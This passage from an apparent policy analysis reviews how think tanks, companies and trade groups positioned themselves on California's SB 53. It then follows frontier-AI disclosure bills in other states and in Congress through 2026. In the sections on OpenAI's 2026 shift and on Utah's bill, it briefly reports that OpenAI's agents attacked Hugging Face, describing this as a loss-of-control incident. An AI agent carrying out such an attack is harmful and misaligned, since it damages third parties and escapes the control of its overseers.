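Think tanks, companies and trade groups usually publish their reasons for supporting or opposing a bill, so their positions are easier to interpret than a legislator's vote. Their positions on SB 53 fall into four categories. Endorsers asked the Legislature or the governor to enact the bill. Groups that gave qualified approval judged the law worthwhile but named defects. Those that accepted it as the lesser evil had wanted something weaker but then welcomed the result. Opponents asked for the bill's defeat or veto, refused to drop their objections without further amendments, or rejected its basic design.

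No free-market think tank is among the supporters that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed on 11 September 2025. The list has 56 entries, three of them for the advocacy group Encode under different names. Most are AI safety groups, unions, privacy campaigners and children's advocates. The Parents Television and Media Council, a socially conservative group, is also listed, but it campaigns about what children watch, not about economic liberty. The list also includes a few small technology companies, such as Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant. As far as anyone knows, none of these companies trains frontier models, so the bill would place little burden on them.

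### Reason Foundation and Dean Ball

Reason Foundation gave SB 53 the clearest approval of any free-market think tank, calling it a better first step than the "heavy-handed" SB 1047. It had doubts about the fixed computing threshold and worried that filings might become a formality, but it still thought other states could use the law as a model until Congress sets a national standard. It published this assessment after Newsom had signed the bill, too late to influence any vote.

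Dean Ball, the critic of SB 1047 who co-wrote the 2024 transparency proposal, had left a post as a White House AI adviser for the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank. Before the final votes on SB 53, he put the chance that Newsom would sign it by the end of September at about 75 percent in Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. He didn't think the bill would calm public fears, since requiring AI companies to disclose how they reduce biological risks wouldn't make the average American trust them more. But he said that this didn't mean the bill "isn't worth doing". That is faint praise, although in August he had also credited SB 53 with "respect for technical reality".

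Reason Foundation and Ball don't sell AI models, so their approval is better evidence of free-market opinion than any company's. But neither relied on the argument that disclosure prevents fraud or helps customers choose. Reason Foundation valued the law mainly because it gives the state information for writing better rules later. Ball expected the average American to care little about the disclosures, which counts against the argument that they help customers choose.

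SB 53 also lets a large developer decide whether to have a separate safety unit, though the developer must describe its internal governance. According to AHI, an educational institute in New York State, Ball worried in 2024 that a separate internal watchdog can set safety engineers against product engineers, who then ignore real warnings. He gave the Challenger and Columbia disasters as examples.

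### The think tanks that had opposed SB 1047

A letter from the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) and seven other organizations listed four objections to the June 2024 version of SB 1047. The signatories included staff of the Abundance Institute, the R Street Institute and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, all of which favour light regulation. SB 53 gave them much of what they had asked for.

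They objected that developers would have to guarantee before training that nobody could misuse their models. They disliked paying fees to a planned state office, the Frontier Model Division, and warned that liability for misuse would gradually end open-source AI near the frontier. SB 53 has no equivalent of the guarantee, the office or the liability.

They also objected to a threshold based on training cost. They said that the cost of a training run is hard to determine, and that as computing gets cheaper, a rival could train a similar model for less six months later and escape the law. SB 53 has no cost test, but its revenue threshold still treats two companies with equally large models differently if only one exceeds it.

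None of the eight organizations appears on the committee's list of supporters and opponents of SB 53, and neither do the Cato Institute and the Mercatus Center, which did not sign the letter. The list includes only those who registered a position with the committee. A scholar at one of these institutes could have praised or attacked the bill elsewhere, and a national think tank has less reason than a trade group to register a position on a state bill.

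One complaint in the letter might explain why SB 53's concessions didn't win over the signatories. They thought SB 1047 would make California "an unfortunate outlier" in American AI policy, and a similar objection could be made to any state law on frontier models. R Street Institute's column *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* argues more broadly that separate state rules put a "mish-mash of hurdles" in front of an industry that crosses state lines, and that they benefit companies with powerful lobbyists.

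That argument applies to a disclosure law as much as to a licence. A critic who accepts it would object to SB 53 because California enacted it, even if they would tolerate the same text from Congress. Other free-market critics might reasonably disagree, since letting states try different rules is a way to find out which ones work.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the last major amendments. Its support for SB 1047 in 2024 was more cautious, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Anthropic would have preferred a federal law, but it liked that SB 53 relied on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047.

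Anthropic isn't a free-market critic, and its reservations about SB 53 would alarm free-market critics. It warned that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models, and it wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and regulators to be able to update the rules. To satisfy opponents, legislators had just taken out of the bill a power to update the rules.

The endorsement also suited Anthropic commercially. The company already published much of what the bill required, and the bill would hold its large rivals to the same duties. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle observed that bans on Sunday liquor sales were supported both by Baptists who disapproved of drinking and by bootleggers who wanted less competition. Anthropic may likewise have had both moral and commercial motives. But SB 53 probably costs too little to hold back many rivals, so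 sincere concern about safety seems at least as likely a motive.

OpenAI sought a way around the state's requirements without registering opposition to the bill. On 11 August 2025 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom asking the state to treat developers as complying with its rules if they signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's code of practice, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The letter did not name SB 53. Transformer points out that the European code requires companies to write safety frameworks but not to publish them in full. Lehane's proposal could therefore have let a developer avoid full publication, the part of SB 53 that matters most to outsiders.

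OpenAI also warned lawmakers that they could be creating the "CEQA of AI innovation", according to *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025). CEQA, the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970, requires public agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. Opponents of new housing often sue under it to delay construction.

The comparison with CEQA is weak in one respect, because SB 53 requires no approval that a lawsuit could delay, and only the Attorney General can seek fines under it. The comparison is more persuasive as a warning that a law's scope can grow. In 1972 the California Supreme Court ruled that CEQA covered private projects that need a permit as well as public works, which greatly expanded its reach.

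When Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI said it was pleased that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*). OpenAI was probably referring to the provision that lets the state accept an equivalent federal reporting rule. That provision gave the company a small part of what Lehane had asked for.

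Meta praised SB 53 only after it became law, calling it "a positive step" towards balanced regulation. The company had also recently set up a super PAC, a fund for political spending, which Transformer says aimed to discourage AI regulation in California. Acceptance as the lesser evil is probably a fairer grade for both companies than qualified approval.

News reports disagree about how strongly the two companies opposed SB 53. Government Technology's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* places them among the most vocal opponents, while KQED says that other developers besides Anthropic supported Wiener's effort. Both descriptions seem exaggerated. The committee lists neither company as an opponent, and Meta issued its statement when the bill was signed. Transformer heard that the industry made most of its complaints privately, in Wiener's office.

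### Investors in start-ups

Collin McCune, head of government affairs at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, praised SB 53's "thoughtful provisions" for start-ups. But he objected that it regulates how companies develop AI, which he said could squeeze out start-ups and entrench the biggest companies.

This is hard to reconcile with the text, which puts all the heavier duties on the biggest companies and doesn't tell anyone how to train a model. McCune's worry makes more sense for a young company that expects to pass $500 million in revenue soon.

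His other objection would apply whatever SB 53 required. He told Reuters that the law's "biggest danger" was the precedent it set for states to govern a national market, which could leave start-ups facing 50 sets of rules. Reason Foundation had the same worry but reached almost the opposite conclusion, because if states copied one narrow law, companies wouldn't have to follow a dozen different ones.

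That September, two of McCune's colleagues, Matt Perault and Jai Ramaswamy, made a constitutional version of the argument, according to Villpress' *Anthropic endorses California's AI safety bill, SB 53*. They wrote that many state AI bills risk violating the Commerce Clause, which limits how far a state can burden trade beyond its borders. The Supreme Court had made such claims harder to win in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), when it rejected a challenge to a California pork law that mostly affected farmers elsewhere. Concessions on audits or fines would not have answered the constitutional objection.

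American Innovators Network's *"Little Tech" Responds to Governor Newsom Signing SB 53 Into Law* (2025) takes a milder line on behalf of start-ups. The group said it shared the bill's aim of greater transparency but feared that regulating AI "at the model level" would produce a patchwork of state rules, and it wanted a federal framework instead. It still opposed the law's design, but it accepted the purpose of disclosure, while few of SB 1047's opponents accepted the purpose of that bill's liability rules.

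### Trade groups

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 1047 and SB 53 for almost entirely different reasons. Its *Request for Veto* (2024) criticized SB 1047 for requiring unrealistic guarantees and shutdown switches, imposing liability "regardless of culpability", and making computing firms identify their customers. SB 53 contains none of these provisions. In 2025 the Chamber, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet acknowledged "meaningful improvements" to SB 53 but opposed it unless legislators amended it further.

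Besides complaining about fines, redactions and whistleblowers, the three groups called quarterly reports on internal models unnecessary. They said that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days of an incident, and that a developer shouldn't have to answer for models that unrelated companies had substantially modified. The objection about modified models was reasonable, but the one about incidents was weaker because SB 53 lets a company amend its report when it learns more. These are mostly requests to make compliance clearer or cheaper, which a group can make without opposing disclosure in principle.

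CCIA had opposed SB 1047 because the bill "holds developers responsible for the unforeseen uses of technology", according to CCIA's statement on the veto. SB 53 doesn't do this, but Lima-Strong reports that CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, another technology trade group, still urged Newsom to veto it. Two weeks after he signed it, CCIA (2025) complained about the cumulative effect of new technology laws and pressed him to veto two other bills.

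The Chamber of Progress describes itself as centre-left, so its opposition is weak evidence of what libertarian principles imply. In 2024 it joined a coalition that urged Newsom to veto SB 1047 and called the harms the bill was meant to prevent "theoretical" (Chamber of Progress, *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill*). A year later, one of its analysts objected that SB 53 "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm" and lacked clear standards.

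This objection would rule out almost any preventive law. Clearer standards for safety testing would also have made SB 53 more like the prescriptive rules that the industry had fought in SB 1047.

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which represents large employers in the region, also opposed both bills. On the day Newsom signed SB 53, the group's chief executive promised to work with him so that new laws "don't impose undue burdens" on innovative companies. The chief executive did not praise the act or call for its repeal.

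### How positions changed between the two bills

Some of SB 1047's other opponents said little or nothing publicly about its successor, SB 53. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) calls SB 1047 premature and warns that it would duplicate federal work. *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), from the Software & Information Industry Association and the Consumer Technology Association, warns that the bill would damage innovation and national security. Of these three groups, only the Consumer Technology Association registered opposition to SB 53.

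NetChoice, a trade group that campaigns for free enterprise online, is harder to classify. In a letter on 29 September 2025, it asked Newsom to veto five bills, and SB 53 was not among them (Lilly, 2025, *One Big Beautiful Veto Request*). But Newsom signed SB 53 the same day (Daily Journal, 2025, *Tech groups press Newsom to veto more AI and social media bills*), so NetChoice may have left it out only because it was too late to request a veto.

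| Body | Position on SB 1047 | Position on SB 53 | Grade on SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cautious support, 2024 | Urged passage, 8 September 2025 | Endorsement |
| Reason Foundation | Called it "heavy-handed" in hindsight | "Better first step", after the signing | Qualified approval |
| Dean Ball | Opposed, 2024 | Worth doing, September 2025 | Qualified approval |
| OpenAI | Opposed, 2024 | Sought a way round state rules, 11 August 2025; "pleased" at the signing | Lesser evil |
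| Meta | Opposed, 2024 | "A positive step", at the signing | Lesser evil |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed, by July 2024 | Praised some provisions and objected to the design, at the signing | Opposition |
| American Innovators Network | No known position | Shared the aim and objected to the design, 30 September 2025 | Opposition |
| Chamber of Progress | Asked for a veto, 2024 | Registered opposition, then asked for a veto, September 2025 | Opposition |
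| Silicon Valley Leadership Group | Asked for a veto, 2024 | Registered opposition by 11 September 2025 | Opposition |
| Consumer Technology Association | Asked for a veto, 30 August 2024 | Registered opposition by 11 September 2025 | Opposition |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Asked for a veto, 6 September 2024 | Opposed unless amended, September 2025 | Opposition |
| CCIA | Asked for a veto, 2024 | Opposed unless amended, then asked for a veto, September 2025 | Opposition |
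| TechNet | Objected, 2024 | Opposed unless amended, September 2025 | Opposition |
| R Street Institute | Asked for a veto, 2024 | None registered | None |
| Abundance Institute, Competitive Enterprise Institute | Signed the letter of June 2024 | None registered | None |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Asked for a veto, 22 August 2024 | None registered | None |
| NetChoice | Asked for a veto, 2024 | None registered; left out of its veto request, 29 September 2025 | None |
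| Cato Institute, Mercatus Center | Signed neither joint letter | None registered | None |

SB 53 gained supporters overall, and Lima-Strong thinks they came from a broader range of groups than SB 1047's. Among free-market critics, it gained only one think tank and one well-known analyst, and neither asked for a yes vote. Elon Musk said in August 2024 that California should probably pass SB 1047, but his company xAI is not on the list of SB 53's supporters, and it later sued to block the state's law on disclosing training data.

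The drop in opposition is clearer. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* has eight signatories, including NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and the technology think tank TechFreedom. Counting the June 2024 letter and business groups' separate veto requests as well, at least 20 organizations wrote against SB 1047. Only five of them, all business groups, registered opposition to SB 53, including two that opposed it unless amended.

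This comparison exaggerates the change somewhat, because signing a joint letter takes less effort than registering with a committee. Opponents may also have seen less need to organise against a bill that Newsom seemed likely to sign. But the public argument over SB 53 was clearly quieter than the one over SB 1047. In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz published an open letter claiming that SB 1047 would "stifle open-source AI", and Wiener told Fortune (2024) that he hadn't appreciated how toxic the division was.

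Meanwhile, the industry was preparing to spend more on politics. Two super PACs started in August 2025, one from Meta and the other, Leading the Future, backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. Both were set up to fight AI regulation in general, so their existence doesn't show how much anyone disliked SB 53.

According to Transformer, the groups that remained opposed went from citing liability and the supposed threat of prison to citing paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. They had to drop the liability objection once legislators removed the liability rule, but a group whose main objection really was liability should have become neutral at that point. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, concluded that some of these groups "are just never going to be happy".

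He may be right about the trade groups, whose members pay them to reduce the cost of regulation, but his description is less fair to the think tanks. Most of them stayed off the list of opponents once the rules they had criticised were removed.

Joint letters are also an unreliable guide to the signers' principles. In 2024, R Street and TechFreedom, which usually want less government, signed a veto request that included a complaint that legislators had reduced CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster, to a feasibility study. They probably signed because they supported the veto, even if they didn't agree with every paragraph.

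### OpenAI's change of position in 2026

In 2025 OpenAI wanted federal agreements or the European code to stand in for California's requirements. In August 2026, a few weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen SB 53. Reuters reported on 9 September that OpenAI was also calling for mandatory national safety rules.

OpenAI still wanted national rules, but it now wanted them to be compulsory. Self-interest could partly explain this, because one federal law might displace several stricter state laws, and a company under investigation benefits from looking responsible. Self-interest is a weaker explanation for asking California for a stronger law, since OpenAI would have to comply with it. The attack on Hugging Face is the most likely cause of the change, so the change is poor evidence that the free-market case for disclosure had persuaded OpenAI.

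## Disclosure rules in other states and in Congress

Republicans couldn't have stopped SB 53 in California, so other states offer a second test of the compromise. Democrats wrote similar bills in New York and Illinois, and Republicans wrote them in Michigan and Utah, where their party controlled the chamber that had to vote first.

### New York, Illinois and Michigan

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53. Two Democrats, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, sponsored the RAISE Act. The version that passed was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but also forbade them to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first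 violation and $30 million for later ones.

The Senate passed the bill 58–1 and the Assembly 119–22. Even if every Democrat voted yes, at least 17 of the 22 Republican senators and 16 of the 47 Assembly Republicans must have joined them.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, according to the business news site PYMNTS. Hochul, a Democrat, had insisted on a lighter law than the version most Republican senators voted for. The amendments she negotiated removed the ban on risky releases, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought most of the text into line with SB 53. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

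Illinois's SB 315, sponsored by Democratic Senator Mary Edly-Allen, follows the California and New York laws but goes further by adding a yearly audit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain that it is the first state law to make large developers hire an independent auditor to check their compliance. The audits start in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, and the maximum fines are the same as in New York.

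The Senate passed SB 315 by 52–5 and the House by 110–0 in May 2026, according to the website Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). Democrats held 40 Senate seats and 78 House seats, so at least 12 of the 19 Republican senators and 32 of the 40 Republican representatives must have voted yes.

In Michigan, the Republican representative Sarah Lightner introduced HB 4668 in June 2025. It would require the largest developers to publish safety protocols, hire an outside auditor every year and protect whistleblowers. The bill hadn't become law by July 2026, but Lightner had proposed compulsory audits about a year before Illinois enacted them.

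| Bill | Sponsor's party | Main duties | Votes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | Democratic | Safety framework and incident reports | Senate 58–1, Assembly 119–22, on a stricter version | Signed December 2025 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Democratic | Safety framework, incident reports and yearly audits | Senate 52–5, House 110–0 | Signed July 2026 |
| Michigan, HB 4668 | Republican | Safety protocol, yearly audits and whistleblower protection | No known floor vote | Not law by July 2026 |
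| Utah, HB 286 | Republican | Safety and child-protection plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection | House committee 8–0 | Died in the House, March 2026 |

At least 80 percent of Illinois's House Republicans supported mandatory audits, while only 20 percent of California's Assembly Republicans voted for a law without them. These votes are hard to reconcile with the idea that Republicans will accept disclosure rules but nothing stricter.

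How Illinois handled the bill may explain part of the difference. The Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, reports that amendments addressed concerns from Senate Republicans and from Anthropic about who could act as an auditor, what an audit would cover and how it would protect company secrets. Another amendment ruled out lawsuits by private citizens. California's sponsor had also made concessions, but mostly to business groups and during a fight over congressional districts. AI had also become visibly more capable by May 2026. Even so, Republicans were a minority in Illinois and New York as well, so they gave up little by supporting the bills.

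### Utah's Republican bill and the White House

Utah's HB 286, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), is a better test because Republicans had the votes to pass or defeat it. Its sponsors, Representative Doug Fiefia and Senator Michael McKell, are both Republicans. The bill copies much of SB 53, including both of its thresholds, the ten topics for a safety plan and the good-faith exception.

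It was stricter than SB 53 in several places. Companies had to describe their safety practices "in detail". The ban on false statements also covered misleading omissions, so a company could break it by leaving out a bad test result. A developer had to report any loss of control that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, even if nobody was hurt. That wording would have made it much harder for OpenAI to argue that its agents' attack on Hugging Face wasn't reportable. Fines could reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

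The bill also required large developers to publish a child-protection plan if they had a chatbot that minors were likely to use and that had at least a million monthly users. SB 53 has no such requirement. Fiefia argued for the bill mainly on this ground. He told colleagues about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. Raine's family blames the chatbot in a lawsuit against OpenAI.

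On the other hand, HB 286 did not require smaller frontier developers to publish the basic transparency report that SB 53 requires, and it did not plan a public computing cluster. *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026), a column in the conservative Washington Examiner, praised the bill for creating no new agency, leaving technical design alone and giving trial lawyers no new right to sue. However, employees could sue over retaliation under the bill.

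A Utah House committee approved HB 286 on 27 January, with eight votes in favour, none against and two members not voting (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). On 12 February the White House sent the Senate's Republican majority leader a one-sentence memo. *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) calls the bill "unfixable" and says that it goes against the administration's AI agenda. The memo gives no reason and suggests no amendment.

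Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that White House officials had already spent about two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill. A source told Axios that one official had said that nothing Fiefia could do would make him happy.

Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) says that House Majority Leader Casey Snider moved to "circle" the bill, or put it on hold, a few days after the memo. But the record in FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) dates that step to 5 February, a week before the memo. The memo therefore can't have caused the first delay, though the earlier calls to Fiefia might have. The House never took the bill up again, and BillTrack50 (2026) shows that it was filed on 6 March with the bills that did not pass.

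Utah Republicans gave two reasons for letting the state's AI bill die. House Speaker Mike Schultz said he understood the administration's concern about a state writing rules on national security (Cabrera, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*, 2026). Republican leaders also worried that rules on how companies develop AI would drive those companies abroad. McKell also told reporters that the White House had raised national security, but didn't explain how the bill threatened it (KUER, *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill*, 2026).

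National security is a good reason to want one federal rule for weapons-related risks, but it is a weak objection to HB 286, which let companies redact anything sensitive and planned for the state to accept equivalent federal reporting instead. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, had repeatedly said that a patchwork of state rules would be too onerous for the industry. If that was the real objection, no amendment to HB 286 could have met it, which fits what Axios's source said. Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz had raised the same objection to SB 53.

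While HB 286 was on hold, the Utah House passed another of Fiefia's bills, which would forbid companion chatbots to encourage minors to harm themselves and require hourly reminders that they aren't human. That bill limits what a product may do, which is more restrictive than requiring a company to publish a plan. Utah's Republicans seem to have cared more about whether a rule was the state's to make than about how much it required.

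Many Republicans elsewhere sided with Fiefia. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) reports that fifty Republican state lawmakers wrote to President Trump in March to defend state AI laws as conservative. Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, thought regulation should be left to the states. In June Fiefia beat a sitting Republican in a state Senate primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Voters evidently didn't punish him for the bill, although many things affect a local primary.

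### Whether disclosure was only a first step

Milton Friedman's warning that light rules lead to heavier ones seems fairly accurate in the case of Illinois. Nine months after California enacted a law without audits, Illinois copied it and added them. Fiefia said in December 2026 that Utah lawmakers were considering compulsory audits but didn't want to expand government to get them.

But the sequence doesn't show that information from the disclosures led to the audits. When Illinois legislators voted in May 2026, SB 53's duties had been in force for less than five months, and California hadn't yet published any summary of incidents. The idea of audits also predates all of these laws. SB 53 included them until September 2025, and Michigan's bill contained them before that.

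A critic can answer that this proves the point in another way, because advocates had wanted audits from the beginning, accepted disclosure when they couldn't get more, and asked for audits again in the next state. California's legislators could not have made a promise that bound legislators in Illinois, so anyone who supported SB 53 hoping to end the debate misjudged what one state's law can settle.

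Colorado, unlike some other states, moved from stricter rules towards disclosure. It passed a broad law on AI discrimination in 2024, and xAI and the US Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026 the state replaced the law with one based on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) says this removed many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

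Illinois's audit requirement is closer to free-market principles than a licence would be, because the audit mainly checks whether a company has done what it said it would. The trade group CCIA objected that no credible market in AI audits yet existed. Legislators partly allowed for this by not requiring audits until 2028. A harder problem is that the company picks and pays its own auditor, who then has a reason to be lenient.

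### Disclosure in exchange for preemption

If states can keep adding duties, a company gains little by accepting a light rule in one of them. Many free-market groups have therefore sought preemption from Congress, meaning a federal law that displaces state ones. In exchange for the states giving up some of their power to regulate AI, these groups would accept a national disclosure rule.

Free-market critics first tried to get preemption without giving anything in return. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. Americans for Prosperity, a free-market campaign group, said the moratorium would stop a patchwork of state laws from crushing start-ups, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*. The committee's *List of Supporting Organizations*, apparently for the same measure, includes the Cato Institute, the American Enterprise Institute,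 the Abundance Institute and Andreessen Horowitz.

The Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July 2025 to strip the moratorium from the bill. The margin overstates the opposition, because the measure was already doomed and even Ted Cruz, the Republican senator who had championed it, voted to remove it. Still, a Republican Senate had refused to block state laws without replacing them, and the moratorium's supporters needed a better proposal.

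Two months later, the R Street Institute's Adam Thierer (2025), in *AI at a Crossroads*, urged a House subcommittee to set a national policy promptly. That autumn, Dean Ball drafted a more specific proposal, under which the largest developers would publish their safety plans and the documents describing how their models should behave. In return, the proposal would bar states for three years from passing several kinds of AI law, including rules on algorithmic pricing and discrimination.

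Andreessen Horowitz proposed much less disclosure. Its *Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, from December 2025, proposed that developers publish basic facts about each model, such as who built it, when they released it, its intended uses and the languages it supports. SB 53 requires almost the same facts in the basic report from the smallest frontier developers. Under the roadmap, Congress would govern how companies develop models, while states could still punish harmful uses under general laws. States would have given up the safety framework and incident reports in exchange for information that most companies already provide.

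A safety framework that OpenAI posts to comply with California's SB 53 can also be read in Texas. A federal law with similar requirements would therefore add another enforcer but give the public hardly any new information. If Congress passed such a law in exchange for preempting state laws, companies and free-market groups would benefit much more than the public, because they would gain protection from fifty legislatures.

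The White House meanwhile tried to weaken state laws without offering anything in return. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. Alan Butler, EPIC's president, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the government has to persuade a court that the statute conflicts with the Constitution or with federal law.

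In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. Neither step displaced SB 53, but each gave companies reason to hope they could escape state law without accepting a federal disclosure duty.

### What Republicans and Democrats offered in Congress

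Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption. He persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, according to the Institute for Law & AI. She attributed her decision to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

On 4 June 2026, together with two more Republicans and two more Democrats, they published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft's duties include disclosure about frontier models, a form of third-party audit and a ban on retaliation against whistleblowers. For three years, states could not regulate the development of AI models, though general laws would still apply.

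Both sides criticized the draft. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, warned that the industry would use the freeze to get state laws struck down in court. The trade group NetChoice complained in a Washington Examiner article, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, that "aggressive" audits and data-sharing could expose trade secrets.

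The White House was instead working with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, on a package that combined preemption with age checks and protections for children and artists, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported four days later. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, describes a bill from Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell that relied on voluntary best practices. The foundation argued that under this bill federal agencies could occupy the whole field and so displace state law by implication. Companies would face no new duties, but they would have to convince a court that state law had been displaced.

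Obernolte and Trahan narrowed their draft and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes three tiers. Every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would publish a transparency report. Those with at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years and more than $50 million in revenue would also publish a safety framework, follow it and have an auditor check it every year. The largest, with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue, would need a federally licensed body to assess them continuously.

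Counting spending as well as revenue closes a gap in SB 53, because a young company can spend billions on training before it earns much. The bill would also allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a company that skipped a required audit for a week could owe $7 million, seven times SB 53's maximum for one violation.

| | Draft of June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Trahan's outline, November 2026 |
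|---|---|---|---|
| **What companies disclose** | Information about frontier models | Safety framework, transparency report and redacted audit report | The same, with wider incident reports and new duties on AI that helps build AI |
| **Who checks and enforces** | Federally licensed auditors; fines of $1 million per violation | Auditors; the US Attorney General and state ones that opt in | No full text released |
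| **What states lose** | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | New duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Only laws weaker than the federal one |

The FRONTIER Act now goes beyond disclosure. A new Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and the licensed assessors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model posing an imminent catastrophic risk, provisionally for 45 days and then for 90 days at a time. Three House Republicans sponsored this federal power, which is stronger than anything in SB 1047, a bill that left release decisions to developers.

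That power has a free-market defence. The Institute for Law & AI had warned about the government using legally doubtful powers against an AI company without due process. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to justify an order in writing and at a hearing, a court could review it, and no other federal official could restrict a model on the same ground. Someone who shares Friedrich Hayek's preference for known rules might choose these procedures over improvisation in a crisis.

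Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, Ball's think tank, called the bill "light-touch" and said it left the rest of the industry alone. His praise appears beside statements from AI safety groups in *What They're Saying*, published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The bill he endorsed imposes more duties than SB 53, which no free-market think tank had endorsed before it passed. He seems to have accepted the audits in exchange for a single national standard that covers only a handful of companies.

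The bill left out parts of SB 53 that free-market critics should find easiest to accept. It did not protect whistleblowers, although the June draft had, and Senator Grassley's separate bill to protect them was still in committee. The summary mentions a ban on misrepresentations in the assessors' reports but no general ban on false safety claims. Companies and their critics had bargained mostly over audits and preemption, and by then they hardly discussed the rules against deception.

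### Why safety advocates want more than SB 53

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that favours AI safety rules, had opposed making California's SB 53 a federal standard because it lacks systematic checks. Preemption would make this defect worse, because states could no longer fill the gap. Illinois can now require the audits that SB 53 lacks, but if Congress enacted the same text and barred states from doing more, Illinois would lose its audits and no other state could require them. Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call that ARI's president, Brad Carson, made a similar complaint about the June draft, saying it would turn the states' floor into a federal ceiling.

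A freeze is also risky in a field that changes this fast. If training efficiency keeps doubling every 16 months, the rate Reason Foundation cites, then after the three years in the June draft developers could match a model trained with 10^26 operations by using

10^26 × 2^(−36/16) ≈ 2.1 × 10^25,

about a fifth of the threshold. The FRONTIER Act handles this badly, because its summary lets the new official raise the thresholds by regulation but mentions no power to lower them. That protects small companies from creeping regulation, as free-market critics would want, but it leaves out capable models that companies train more cheaply.

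In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation said the bill improved on the earlier draft but objected to its preemption of state laws and its silence on whistleblowers. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute asked that state laws stay in force until the federal replacements were ready. The bill gives officials 180 days to write three sets of rules, and agencies often miss such deadlines. Unless state laws stay in force until then, companies could spend months under no effective rule.

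The opposing case is strongest where state rules conflict. A company may soon have to report the same incident to California within 15 days and to New York within 72 hours, under different definitions. Filing both reports makes people little safer than filing one good report would. A federal law could remove this duplication and still let states require audits, but only if Congress limits preemption to the details of reporting.

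### The position in December 2026

The White House first tried a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an AI safety accord that no court can enforce. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.

Libertarians should like this arrangement in principle, since the companies bound themselves without an order from a legislature. The companies also accepted an outside auditor, which SB 53 doesn't require. But a company can leave a voluntary accord when it becomes inconvenient. It would face no penalty for withdrawing openly, since laws against deception would apply only if it misled people about what it was doing.

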